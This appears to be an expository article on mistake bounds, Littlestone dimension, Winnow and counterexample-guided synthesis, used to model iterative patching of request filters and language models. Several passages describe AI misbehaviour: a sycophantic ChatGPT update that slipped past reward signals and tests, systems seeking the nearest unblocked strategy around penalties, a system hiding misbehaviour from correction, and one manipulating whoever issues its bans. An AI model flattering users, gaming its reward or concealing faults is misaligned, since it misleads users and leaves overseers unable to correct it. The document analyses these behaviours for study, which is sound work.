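# Mistake bounds and counterexample-guided refinement as models of iterative patching

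## Writing a patching process down as a game

In iterative patching, someone finds a case that a system gets wrong, and the developer changes the system to get that case right and puts it back into use until the next failure. Much software maintenance works this way, and so does much of the training that AI systems receive after their first release. Two fields have a mathematical theory of this loop. Learning theory, which studies how much a procedure can learn from examples, has *mistake bounds*, which limit the number of errors a procedure can make, whatever cases it meets. Program verification, which proves properties of software, has *counterexample-guided refinement*, in which one program looks for a case that refutes the current candidate and another repairs the candidate. The version that writes programs is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

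A developer needs to know whether the patching ever ends, and after how many corrections. Both fields have theorems that answer this question, under assumptions that may not hold for a given process. To check whether they hold, the developer first has to write the process down as a game, with players, moves and a score.

### A filter with 1,024 candidate rules

Suppose a filter sits in front of a chatbot and allows or blocks each request. Each request is an *instance*, the general term for a case the system must handle. The developer has ten detectors, each of which fires on one kind of content: computer code, the name of a private person, the mention of a pathogen, and so on. A candidate rule is a list of detectors, and the filter blocks a request if any detector on the list fires. Each detector is either on the list or off it, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidate rules.

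Each of these is a *hypothesis*, a rule that gives an answer on every instance, and the 1,024 together form the *hypothesis class*. The *target* is the rule that gives the right answer on every request. The developer doesn't know the target. The problem is *realizable* if the target is among the 1,024 candidates, and *agnostic* if it may not be. The *learner* is the procedure that picks the next hypothesis after each correction, so here it is the staff and their tools, not the filter. The *adversary* is whatever chooses the requests, whether that is a team of attackers or an ordinary stream of customers.

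A *counterexample* is an instance on which the current hypothesis is wrong. A *correction* is a counterexample paired with the answer said to be right, and a *patch* is the change the staff make in response. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that agree with every correction so far.

Suppose the staff start with all ten detectors on the list. The filter blocks a request that contains code and names a private person, and a reviewer decides that it should have gone through. Neither of those two detectors can be on the target's list, so the staff strike both, and the version space falls from 1,024 rules to 256. The next wrongly blocked request sets off only the pathogen detector, so the staff strike that too, leaving 128 rules. Since the working list always includes every detector on the target's list, the filter never lets through something it should have blocked. Every correction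 therefore strikes at least one detector, so there can be at most ten corrections. Blum (2025), in *Online learning*, gives this argument for any rule of the form "at least one of these features is present". He also shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes, since an opponent who sends requests with one feature each can force a mistake on every one.

### The prediction game and the query game

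Two papers of 1988 supply the standard forms of the game. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, has the learner predict. One trial goes as follows:

1. The learner receives an instance.
2. The learner predicts the answer, 0 or 1 (for the filter, allow or block).
3. The learner finds out whether the prediction was correct.

The target stays fixed for the whole sequence of trials, and an adversary may choose the instances and their order. Let $M_A(f)$ be the largest number of mistakes that learner $A$ makes on any sequence when the target is $f$. A mistake bound for $A$ is any number that is at least $M_A(f)$ for every $f$ in the class. This definition doesn't involve probability or depend on the length of the sequence.

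This is a strong guarantee, but as Littlestone points out, it doesn't specify how early the mistakes will come, which matters a lot for patching. The adversary can repeat one harmless request a million times before sending one that the filter gets wrong. A developer with a mistake bound of ten who has seen nine mistakes doesn't know whether the tenth will come tomorrow, in three years or never.

In the game of Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, the learner makes the first move:

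1. The learner proposes a complete hypothesis. This is an *equivalence query*.
2. If the hypothesis agrees with the target on every instance, the answer is yes and the game ends.
3. Otherwise the learner receives a counterexample and proposes again.

The counterexample may be any instance on which the proposal and target disagree, and a method counts as successful only if it works whichever one is returned. The score is the number of queries. The *checker* answers the queries and may be a program, a test suite, a model or a person. The property it tests is the *specification*. Unlike the prediction game, this game has a visible end, because a yes answer means that nothing is left to correct. But Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer such queries correctly, and offered tests on random instances as a practical substitute.

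Despite this difference, the two scores are almost equal, which Littlestone proved by converting each kind of learner into the other. A prediction learner's current state determines how it would answer every possible next instance, and that function is its current hypothesis. The converted learner proposes this hypothesis as an equivalence query. Any counterexample is an instance on which the prediction learner would err, so the prediction learner updates on it, and its new hypothesis becomes the next query. Each counterexample counts as one mistake, so a learner with a mistake bound of $M$ needs at most $M+1$ queries, including the last one, which is answered yes.

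For the other direction, use the query learner's latest proposal to predict every instance until a prediction fails, then pass the failed instance on as the counterexample. Each mistake uses up a query, so $Q$ queries mean at most $Q$ mistakes. With the best possible learner in each game,

$$M \le Q \le M + 1.$$

The conversion into queries discards every trial on which the learner was right. The mistake bound still applies because it holds for every sequence, including one made up entirely of mistakes. For the filter with ten detectors, this gives at most ten corrections and eleven proposals.

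The right-hand inequality requires that the learner be free to propose rules from outside the hypothesis class. A learner that stays within the class is *proper*, and one that may propose anything is *improper*. For example, the detector lists could be replaced with 1,024 rules, each of which blocks exactly one of 1,024 known attack prompts and allows the rest. In the prediction game, the learner can allow everything until it errs, and that single mistake reveals the prompt to block. But "allow everything" isn't one of the 1,024 rules. An improper learner can propose it anyway and finish in two queries. A proper learner has to propose something like "block prompt 17", and a hostile checker can reply each time that this prompt was fine, which eliminates only one rule. Angluin showed that such a checker can force $2^n - 1$ queries when there are $2^n$ rules of this kind, which is 1,023 here.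 The distinction matters for neural networks because updating a network ordinarily produces another setting of the same network, not a vote among many settings.

### One release cycle of a language model

OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), says it takes a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses from humans or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning. In that last stage the model responds to prompts, several reward signals rate the responses, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely. Once the model is in use, complaints, ratings and test results feed into the next update. The roles in the game are roughly as follows.

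| Role | Request filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | one request | one prompt, with the conversation and any stored memory that comes with it |
| Hypothesis | one list of detectors | the behaviour of one released version on every prompt |
| Hypothesis class | the 1,024 lists | every version that the training pipeline could produce |
| Learner | the staff who edit the list | the training pipeline and its staff |
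| Adversary | whoever sends requests | users, testers and evaluation suites |
| Target | the list that is right on every request | the behaviour that the developer wants on every prompt |
| Correction | a request with the right answer | a bad response with a rating or a better response |
| Round | one edit of the list | one release |

In the game, the learner is the patching pipeline and the released model is a hypothesis, even though people describe the model as learning. The model's ability to adapt within a conversation is part of the behaviour that the hypothesis fixes. Any mistake bound therefore applies to the pipeline.

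The table also leaves out that a prompt to a chatbot may have thousands of good responses, whereas a filter has one right answer per request. The learner needs to produce only one good response, but the feedback may reveal all of them, one of them, or only whether the learner's response was good. According to *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), this mismatch causes most of the difficulty even when the data are a random sample.

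Suppose that each of 1,024 candidate rules now assigns a *set* of acceptable responses to every prompt, and that after each attempt the learner sees one acceptable response. A plain majority vote among the surviving rules no longer works. When the learner's response was bad, many wrong rules may accept both that response and the good one on display, so a mistake need not eliminate anything. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gets round this with weights. Every rule starts at weight 1, and the learner outputs the response with the greatest total weight behind it. After seeing the demonstrated response, the learner

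- sets a rule's weight to zero if the rule rejects the demonstration,
- doubles the weight if the rule accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own response,
- leaves the weight alone if the rule accepts both.

The learner's response had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration had, so the zeroing removes at least as much weight as the doubling adds. The total never grows and stays at or below 1,024, while the target's weight doubles at every mistake. After $M$ mistakes, $2^M \le 1{,}024$, so $M$ is at most ten. The learner never has to be told that one of its responses was bad.

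Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, applied this kind of bound to text generation. One of their examples again shows that the number of mistakes gives little information about when they happen. If two candidate languages share $n$ strings, a good generator errs at most once, but the error may come as late as step $n+1$.

So mistakes can still be bounded when a prompt has several good answers, provided that the feedback is rich enough. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback: one acceptable response, one acceptable response plus whether the learner erred, and the full set of acceptable responses. For realizable problems, the paper gives the exact optimal mistake bound under each. Without realizability, there is a class of just three hypotheses for which the learner's *regret*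 (its mistakes minus those of the best hypothesis in the class) can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the learner sees only one acceptable response, but stays constant if it sees the whole set. The paper sets aside a still poorer kind of feedback, the bare verdict "wrong", which is pretty close to a user's thumbs-down, because the learner can then err on the same prompt again and again, depending on how many responses there are to try.

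The mapping also fits poorly on timing. The theorems have the learner update after every mistake, whereas a language model stays fixed for weeks while failures accumulate. Willison notes that by May 2025 the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. Part of the guarantee still holds. If the staff run each batch of failures through a mistake-bounded learner, and the batch contains at least one counterexample to the version in use, then every faulty release uses up at least one of the permitted mistakes. A bound of ten would allow at most ten faulty releases, but it would not limit the number of faulty responses, because a million users can run into the same failure before the next release.

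The failures reported also depend on which version is deployed, because testers probe the current model's weak points and users flag what it did to them. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) starts from this dependence and treats deployment as a sequence of equivalence queries. Worst-case bounds still hold, since they already allow the adversary to tailor each instance to the current hypothesis. But developers can't reliably use a dwindling list of complaints about one version to predict complaints about the next.

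The last strain, that no one has the target, is probably the most serious. The pipeline uses graders, reward signals and test suites as substitutes. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, from May 2025, describes how this went wrong in an update that made ChatGPT flatter and agree with its users too readily. The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The tests before release missed the shift. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of intended behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company admitted, in a passage that *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes, that no deployment evaluation tracked it. In the query game, this means the checker returned yes to a hypothesis that differed from the target on a point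 the developer had already put in writing. A theorem about the number of queries needed to reach a yes does not rule out this kind of error.

### When the patched system does the searching

The filter only responds to requests, and somebody else finds its weak points. A well-known argument in AI alignment concerns systems that do the searching themselves. Suppose a system picks whatever action scores best by some criterion, and the developers dislike that action and add a penalty for it. The system now picks the best action that escapes the penalty, which is likely to be very similar to the penalized one and may be just as bad. This is the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In the standard example, a system with the goal of making people happy gives them heroin, and after the developers ban heroin, it finds another chemical with the same effect.

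The argument applies only under three conditions. The system must be searching, so that whatever led it to the blocked action also leads it to neighbouring ones. The domain must be too rich for the developers to list those neighbours, unlike noughts and crosses, where they could check every square. And the system must lack a complete criterion of what the developers value. A chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so nobody has to patch it move by move to make it play to win.

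Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is a clear early example of rule changes opening new loopholes. It designed fleets for a naval wargame and exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with support vessels in the rear. The organisers changed the rule for 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing down the fleet. One tournament is thin evidence about AI training.

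In the argument's version of the game, the patched system is the adversary. The hypothesis is the current set of prohibitions, and the learner is the staff who extend it. The system supplies each instance, an action that the prohibitions permit and the target forbids. This alone doesn't break a mistake bound, which holds against any choice of instances. But if each patch closes only the loophole just used, corrections don't generalize. With 1,024 possible loopholes, any subset of which may need closing, there are $2^{1024}$ candidate rules, and the adversary can force 1,024 corrections instead of ten. A system that becomes more capable also gains new actions, so the list of loopholes grows while the staff work through it. Staff can correct only the failures they see, so a system that hid its misbehaviour would receive no corrections. Some single failures may also be too harmful to count as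 one mistake among ten.

One proposed remedy is to have the system treat the patches as examples. A cleaning robot that has received separate bans on breaking white vases, blue vases and red vases should infer that it shouldn't break vases. In the game, this gives the learner a class of broader rules, so one correction can settle many cases. It is unclear how far a system could generalise this way. Inferring from bans on breaking vases and the like that it mustn't imprison children would be a much bigger achievement, and the system might instead infer that it should manipulate the person who issues the bans. A sceptic can fairly object that competent developers don't write patches as narrow as "no white vases" to begin with, but a broad rule is easier to state than to convey to a system. For example, a person can just say "poisonous", but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated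 boundary.

*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives a formal model of a fairly similar situation in learning theory. The learner first commits to a classifier. An agent then sees the classifier and moves from its true position to a permitted neighbouring position that gets the favourable answer, if there is one. The learner observes only where the agent ended up. For the filter, the agent is a user who rewords a blocked request until it passes. The paper establishes exactly how many mistakes the best deterministic learner can be forced to make in the realizable case, and the number depends on the permitted moves as well as on the hypothesis class.

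The number of mistakes can depend heavily on which moves are allowed. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) allowed moves other than steps within a fixed distance. They found that the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, even if the learner sees both the original position and the new one. With 1,024 candidate rules, that means a thousand mistakes, up to a constant factor, compared with at most ten in the ordinary game. The match to the alignment argument is imperfect, because these agents only want to pass the filter, whereas the system in that argument may be pursuing anything.

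### What to check, and in what order

Anyone claiming a guarantee for a particular patching process has to answer a series of questions. A bad answer to an early question often makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. How many corrections can the hypothesis class require?
2. Can a program find the counterexamples, and does its failure to find one prove anything?
3. What does the count become for a class as large as the settings of a neural network?
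4. Is any candidate in the class right on every instance?
5. How many of the corrections are themselves wrong?
6. Does the checker's specification match what the designer wants?
7. Which failures never reach the learner, because nobody notices or reports them?
8. Does the guarantee hold against an opponent, or only for typical inputs?
9. If it fails against an unrestricted opponent, what limits on the opponent would restore it, and are they realistic?
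10. Does a training update preserve the earlier corrections?
11. Could anyone afford to run the learner that the theorem describes?
12. Do the target and the model stay the same for long enough for the count to finish?

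## Counting how many corrections the process can need

The staff in the filter example needed at most ten corrections because each one removed a detector from the list. That argument works only for lists. A more general argument uses only the number of candidate rules, and the bound it gives depends on how many of them each correction eliminates.

### Following the majority

Suppose the staff always deploy an arbitrary rule that agrees with every correction so far. When it fails, they can eliminate that rule but perhaps no other, so with 1,024 candidates they could need 1,023 corrections. This can happen with an ordinary class of rules. Suppose a classifier gives each request a whole-number risk score from 1 to 1,023, and the filter blocks every score at or above a cut-off. The cut-off can be any whole number from 1 to 1,024, where 1,024 blocks nothing. The staff start at 1 and raise the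 cut-off just enough to settle each complaint. If the right cut-off is 1,024, they may get a complaint about score 1, then one about score 2, and so on up to 1,023.

The *halving algorithm*, an idea that Littlestone traces to several earlier papers, avoids this by consulting the whole version space. The proof of its mistake bound is short:

1. On each request, the filter gives the answer that most of the surviving rules give.
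2. If that answer is wrong, at least half of the surviving rules were wrong, and the staff eliminate them all.
3. After $M$ mistakes, at most $|H|/2^M$ rules survive, where $|H|$ is the size of the class.
4. The target is in the class and never gives a wrong answer, so at least one rule always survives. Hence $1 \le |H|/2^M$, or $M \le \log_2 |H|$.

With 1,024 candidate rules, the slowest possible elimination leaves 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 after successive mistakes, so only the target is left after ten mistakes. Doubling the number of candidates raises this maximum by one, and a million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes.

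The staff never have to count votes among the possible lists of detectors. If $j$ of the remaining detectors fire on a request, only one in $2^j$ of the lists made from those remaining would allow it, so the majority vote is to block (or a tie, if $j=1$). Striking detectors off the full list is therefore equivalent to running the halving algorithm. Angluin noticed the same thing about a related family of logical formulas, but warned that keeping an explicit list of the surviving hypotheses is infeasible for most domains.

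### Mistake trees

The halving bound can be much higher than the number of corrections needed. For the 1,024 rules that each block exactly one known attack prompt, the bound is log₂ 1,024 = 10, but the process needs at most one correction.

To find the true number for any class, consider what the adversary needs. It needs a plan that specifies an instance to send and, for each of the two possible answers, what to send next. Littlestone called such a plan a *mistake tree*. Here is one for a small version of the risk score, with scores from 1 to 3 and cut-offs from 1 to 4:

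- Send score 2.
  - If the right answer is "block", send score 1. The answer "block" now leaves only cut-off 1, and "allow" leaves only cut-off 2.
  - If the right answer is "allow", send score 3. The answer "block" now leaves only cut-off 3, and "allow" leaves only cut-off 4.

This tree is two levels deep. It is *complete*, meaning that for every path from top to bottom, the class has a rule that gives all the answers along that path. The *Littlestone dimension* $L$ of a class is the depth of its deepest complete tree.

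An adversary with a complete tree of depth $L$ can force $L$ mistakes. It sends the instance at the top, waits for the prediction, declares the opposite answer correct and follows the branch for that answer, then repeats this at each level. At the bottom, the learner has made $L$ mistakes, and some rule in the class agrees with all the adversary's answers. That rule becomes the target. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary could have simulated the whole exchange and fixed the same target before it began.

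Littlestone also found a learner, the *Standard Optimal Algorithm*, that never makes more than $L$ mistakes. Like halving, it splits the surviving rules for each instance into those that allow it and those that block it, but it gives the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension rather than the group with more rules.

Suppose the surviving rules have dimension $d$. The two groups can't both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under the current instance would give a complete tree of depth $d+1$. So the group the learner predicts against has dimension at most $d-1$, and only that group survives a mistake. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and a class of dimension zero contains a single rule, on which the learner can't err.

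The same reasoning gives a way to compute the dimension from smaller cases, which Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, state as

$$L(H) = 1 + \max_x \min\{L(H_{x,0}),\, L(H_{x,1})\},$$

where $H_{x,y}$ is the set of rules that give answer $y$ on instance $x$, and the empty class has dimension $-1$. The maximum is there because the adversary chooses the instance, and the minimum because a mistake by a good learner leaves the group with the smaller dimension.

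Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm can disagree, and Littlestone gives a small example with nine rules and eight requests. Five rules each block a different one of the first five requests and nothing else. The other four all block request six, and between them they cover every combination of answers on requests seven and eight. If request six arrives first, Halving counts five rules against four and allows it. If that is wrong, the other four rules remain, and the adversary can force mistakes on requests seven and eight, for three in all. The Standard Optimal Algorithm blocks request six, because the group of four has dimension 2 and the group of five has dimension 1. If that is wrong, it makes at most one more mistake on the remaining five rules. It never makes more than two mistakes on this class, whatever the order of requests.

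The Littlestone dimension also has a floor that is often easy to compute. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of instances that the class can label in every possible way. The adversary can send the members of such a set one after another, without adapting to the answers, and contradict the learner each time. Hence

$$\text{VC dimension} \le L \le \log_2 |H|.$$

All three are equal for the list of detectors. Ten requests that each set off a different detector can have any of 1,024 patterns of right answers, so the VC dimension is already ten.

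### Cut-offs and bands

For the risk score, the VC dimension is 1, which makes it an almost useless lower bound. No cut-off blocks a lower score and allows a higher one, so no two scores can be labelled in every possible way. But the adversary can force ten mistakes by sending score 512, which splits the 1,024 cut-offs into two groups of 512, then the score that halves the remaining group, and so on. The Littlestone dimension is therefore ten, the maximum for 1,024 rules.

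Now let the score be any real number between 0 and 1. The adversary sends 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the adversary says that it should have been allowed, so the cut-off lies above 0.5, and sends 0.75 next. If the filter allows it, the adversary says that it should have been blocked and sends 0.25 next. After ten mistakes, the cut-off is confined to an interval of width 1/1,024, but that interval still contains infinitely many possible cut-offs. The adversary can keep bisecting forever, so this class has no finite mistake bound, even though its VC dimension is 1.

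Rounding the score restores a finite mistake bound. A class of $c$ cut-offs on a grid has Littlestone dimension $\lfloor \log_2 c \rfloor$, so a cut-off on a score stored in 32 bits can be learned with at most 32 mistakes. Each extra bit of precision raises the bound by one.

In an intermediate case, every run has finitely many mistakes but nobody can say in advance how many. Let the score be a whole number with no upper limit. The staff allow everything until the first mistake, at some score $x$. The cut-off is then at most $x$, and bisection finds it with at most $\log_2 x$ further mistakes. That is nine more if $x$ is 1,000 and 19 more if $x$ is a million, but the adversary chooses $x$, so no limit covers every run. According to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), a learner with this weaker guarantee exists exactly when the class has no mistake tree of infinite depth. The whole-number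 scores meet this condition even though they have trees of every finite depth. Real-valued cut-offs have an infinite tree, so no learner has even the weaker guarantee for them. Knowing that the number of corrections is finite therefore does not give a developer a maximum $M$ to plan for.

Many practical rules have two ends, such as a filter that blocks scores within a certain band. Since a band needs two binary searches, one would guess about $2\log_2 m$ mistakes for $m$ possible scores. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, worked out the exact number. For $m \ge 3$ it is

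$$\max\left(2\left\lfloor \log_2 \tfrac{4(m+1)}{7} \right\rfloor,\; 2\left\lfloor \log_2 \tfrac{2(m+1)}{5} \right\rfloor + 1\right).$$

With 45 possible scores there are 1,036 bands (counting the empty one), about as many as the filter has rules. The formula gives 9 mistakes, and the halving bound is 10. With 1,024 possible scores there are 524,801 bands, the formula gives 18 mistakes, and the halving bound is 19. The limits that Daga and Ramu prove imply that the halving bound is never more than one too high for this class. For rules made of several bands, once the grid is large enough, doubling the number of scores adds exactly two mistakes per band, one for each end.

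They also tested the method most engineers would probably try, which is to allow everything until a request turns up that should have been blocked, and then bisect for each end of the band separately. On a grid of seven scores, an adversary can force this method to make five mistakes, while the optimal learner makes at most four. The same gap of one mistake appears for about half of all grid sizes below 100,000, and it is never larger. When requests arrived at random, the simple method made fewer mistakes on average than the optimal learner, so a developer would have little reason to switch.

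### A few relevant features among thousands

Suppose the developer has 10,000 detectors instead of ten, and the target's list contains five of them. Striking detectors off the full list could now take 9,995 corrections, since an adversary can send harmless requests that each set off one irrelevant detector. Halving needs far fewer if the staff know that the target's list has at most five detectors. There are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ such lists, which gives a bound of 59 mistakes, but nobody can poll that many rules on every request.

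Littlestone's main result was an algorithm, *Winnow*, that gets a comparable bound while storing only one number per detector. Each detector starts with a weight of 1. The filter adds up the weights of the detectors that fire on a request and blocks the request if the total exceeds 5,000, half the number of detectors. The staff change the weights only after a mistake:

- If the filter blocked a harmless request, they set the weight of every detector that fired to zero.
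- If the filter allowed a request that it should have blocked, they double the weight of every detector that fired.

The bound comes from tracking the weights of the five relevant detectors and the total weight. None of the five weights drops to zero, because no relevant detector fires on a harmless request. Every wrongly allowed request sets off at least one relevant detector, whose weight then doubles. The filter would have blocked the request if that weight had been above 5,000, so each weight can double at most 13 times, from 1 to 8,192. With five relevant detectors, the filter can wrongly allow at most $5 \times 13 = 65$ requests.

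The detectors' total weight starts at 10,000. Each wrongly allowed request adds at most 5,000 to it, and each wrongly blocked request removes at least 5,000. The total can't fall below zero, so with at most 65 wrongly allowed requests, there can be at most 67 wrongly blocked ones, or 132 mistakes altogether. Littlestone's general formula for $k$ relevant features among $n$, $2k\log_2 n + 2$, rounds slightly less tightly and gives 134. He also showed that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 50 mistakes here, so Winnow is within a factor of three of the best possible.

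Adding irrelevant detectors raises this bound slowly. Going from 10,000 detectors to a million raises it only from 134 to 201. In experiments that Littlestone cites, the perceptron, an older method that adds to its weights where Winnow multiplies them, made mistakes in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. A developer who isn't sure which kinds of content matter can therefore build many speculative detectors without raising Winnow's bound much. The bound rises much faster with the number of relevant detectors. Once more than about 376 of the 10,000 detectors matter, it exceeds 10,000, and plain striking-off has the better guarantee. The bound also assumes that somebody has already built a detector for each kind of content that matters.

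### When the learner may only propose candidates

Winnow and the majority-vote learner are both improper, meaning they can predict with rules outside the hypothesis class. While learning, Winnow uses weighted sums, which are generally not lists of detectors, and a majority vote among rules may not be one of those rules. A developer who can deploy only members of the class may need far more corrections.

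The clearest case is again the class of 1,024 rules that each block one prompt. An adversary can refuse 1,023 proposals from a proper learner, but an improper learner that starts with "allow everything" needs at most one correction. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that "allow everything" is the majority vote of this class. A counterexample to it eliminates 1,023 rules, while a counterexample to a single-prompt rule may eliminate only that rule. How much a learner learns from a correction thus depends on what it proposed and on who picks the counterexample, since one picked at random would often reveal the target.

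Some classes avoid this problem. If the staff always propose the middle remaining cut-off for the risk score, any counterexample removes at least half of those remaining, so a proper learner matches the halving bound. Crossing detectors off a list is also proper. The three classes below each have 1,024 rules.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Corrections an adversary can force on the best proper learner |
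|---|---|---|---|
| Lists drawn from ten detectors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cut-offs for a score from 1 to 1,023 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Rules that block exactly one of 1,024 prompts | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |

The *dual Helly number* $K$ separates the last row from the others. A set of corrections is unsatisfiable if no candidate satisfies all of them. For a proper learner, $K$ is the smallest number such that every unsatisfiable set contains an unsatisfiable subset of at most $K$ corrections.

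For the cut-offs, $K$ is 2, because any inconsistent set of corrections contains one that blocks some score and another that allows the same score or a higher one. For the lists, $K$ is 11. The worst set consists of a request that sets off all ten detectors and should be blocked, plus ten harmless requests that each set off a different detector. For the one-prompt rules, no rule satisfies all the corrections from "allow prompt 1" through "allow prompt 1,024". If any one of them is removed, the rule that blocks that prompt satisfies the rest, so $K$ is 1,024.

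An adversary can force $K-1$ corrections on a proper learner. It chooses a set of corrections that no candidate satisfies in full, although any $K-1$ of them are satisfied by some candidate. Every candidate the learner proposes therefore violates at least one correction in the set, which the adversary returns. Hanneke and colleagues proved that $L$ and $K$ are the only two obstacles, because the best proper learner needs at least $\max(L, K-1)$ corrections and at most a constant times $L K \log K$. Chase and Freitag (2019), in *Bounds in Query Learning*, had already shown that a bound exists exactly when both kinds of quantity are finite, but their upper limit was of the form $K^L$. When $L$ and $K$ are both ten, that limit is ten billion, while the limit from Hanneke and colleagues is about 230 times the constant. With infinitely many prompts instead of 1,024, $K$ is infinite, so a proper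 learner has no bound even though $L$ is still 1.

A neural network is much like the proper learner because, as Braverman and colleagues observe, changing its parameters within a fixed architecture amounts to staying inside one hypothesis class. Deploying a vote would mean running many networks on every request. Braverman and colleagues add that a vote may not make sense as an answer. Suppose that three surviving rankings of A, B and C are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority preferences form a cycle that no ranking matches. The bounds for halving, the Standard Optimal Algorithm and Winnow therefore don't automatically apply to a single network that the staff keep retraining.

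It's harder to say how many corrections this adds in practice. A large network can easily represent "allow everything", so the one-prompt trap wouldn't work on it in that form. Adding this one rule to the 1,024 reduces the proper learner's count from 1,023 to one, and Chase and Freitag show how to enlarge any class of finite Littlestone dimension for a similar repair without raising the dimension. But careless enlargement raises it. The class of all possible labelings of 1,024 prompts has $K=2$, so being proper adds no corrections, but the class has Littlestone dimension 1,024.

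A developer who can run only a few models may not need the full vote. Hanneke and colleagues proved that majority votes over a limited number of class members can keep mistakes within a constant factor of $L$. That number depends on the class but not on how long the game lasts. For the one-prompt rules, three are enough. Any three different rules block three different prompts, so no prompt gets two votes to block, and the majority allows everything.

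Ordinary retraining would have a further handicap even if the architecture could represent every useful proposal. Halving works because it picks a proposal whose failure would eliminate at least half of the candidates. Training a network on the corrections so far produces a setting that fits them, but does not select it for how many candidates its failure would eliminate. Retraining can therefore behave like the staff in the risk score example, who raised the cut-off one step at a time. The only bound that holds for every learner that just fits the corrections so far is $|H|-1$.

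## Loops in which a program finds the counterexamples

The staff who maintain the filter wait for somebody to report a failure. If the specification is precise enough, a program can search for failures instead, and the loop can run without staff. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes such a loop for writing software. The programmer supplies a *sketch* (a program with blanks in it) and a specification of what the finished program should do. The system searches for values that fill the blanks correctly. This loop was the original form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

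### Filling in a sketch

The task is to find a program $p$ that satisfies the specification on every input $x$. Searching for a program while checking all inputs at once is hard, so CEGIS alternates between two easier searches and keeps a store $E$ of inputs:

1. The synthesizer finds a candidate $p$ that is right on every input in $E$.
2. The checker looks for an input on which $p$ is wrong. If there is none, the loop ends with $p$.
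3. Otherwise the input goes into $E$, and the synthesizer tries again.

Suppose the filter reads requests in blocks of eight characters, and the developer needs a short program that rounds a request's length up to a multiple of eight. The sketch is "add $a$, then round down to a multiple of $b$", with $a$ from 0 to 31 and $b$ from 1 to 32, again giving 1,024 candidates. For every length from 0 to 100, the specification requires the smallest multiple of eight that is at least the length. Among the candidates that fit the store, the synthesizer picks the one with the smallest $a$, breaking ties by the smallest $b$.

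| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Output | Right output | Candidates that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a=0$, $b=1$ | length 1 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | $a=7$, $b=1$ | length 2 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | $a=7$, $b=2$ | length 8 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | $a=7$, $b=8$ | none | | | 1 |

The synthesizer never had to fit more than three lengths, although the final program is correct on all 101. If the checker had returned length 0 in round 2, only the correct program would have been left, and the loop would have ended one round sooner. If the checker had returned only yes or no, the synthesizer would have had to try the candidates in order, and the correct one is the 232nd.

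### Why the loop ends, and when it doesn't

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) identifies the properties that the termination proof needs. The synthesizer must be *consistent*, meaning that it only proposes candidates that fit every stored counterexample. Whenever the current candidate is wrong, the checker must make *progress* by returning a counterexample that rules it out. The checker must also be *honest*, meaning that its counterexamples never rule out a correct candidate.

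Suppose the class is finite and contains a correct candidate. Once a wrong candidate fails, the store holds a counterexample that the candidate doesn't fit, so a consistent synthesizer can't propose that candidate again. The correct candidate fits every counterexample, so the synthesizer never runs out of candidates. The loop therefore ends within the $|H|-1$ counterexamples given in the previous section, which is 1,023 here. If no candidate is correct, the loop ends after at most 1,024 counterexamples, when no candidate fits the store. This is why Solar-Lezama and colleagues could guarantee, in theory, that their synthesizer completes any sketch of a finite program.

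The result is guaranteed to be correct only if the checker finds a counterexample whenever one exists. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2017) distinguishes this kind of checker from a weaker one that reports only the counterexamples it happens to find. With the weaker checker, a loop over a finite class of candidates still ends, but it may end with a wrong candidate that passed. A tool that tries a few thousand prompts on a language model is a weaker checker, and exact verification of neural networks takes a lot of computation. Even a proof covers only the written specification, which may not capture what the designer wants.

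Jha and Seshia describe a way to make fewer full checks when these take a lot of work. A solver finds two candidates that both fit the store but give different outputs on some input, and the loop then requests the correct output for that input. After round 1 of the example, the solver might find $a=7$, $b=1$ and $a=7$, $b=8$, which give different outputs for length 0. The loop needs a full check only when a single candidate is left.

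For an infinite class, the termination proof fails even if the synthesizer and checker are perfect. Suppose the candidates are "accept every length up to $n$" for each whole number $n$, plus the target, "accept every length". A synthesizer that always proposes the smallest $n$ that fits the counterexamples so far will propose 0 and get length 1 as a counterexample, then propose 1 and get length 2, and so on, without ever repeating a candidate or reaching the target.

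### Three recipes for an end in finite time

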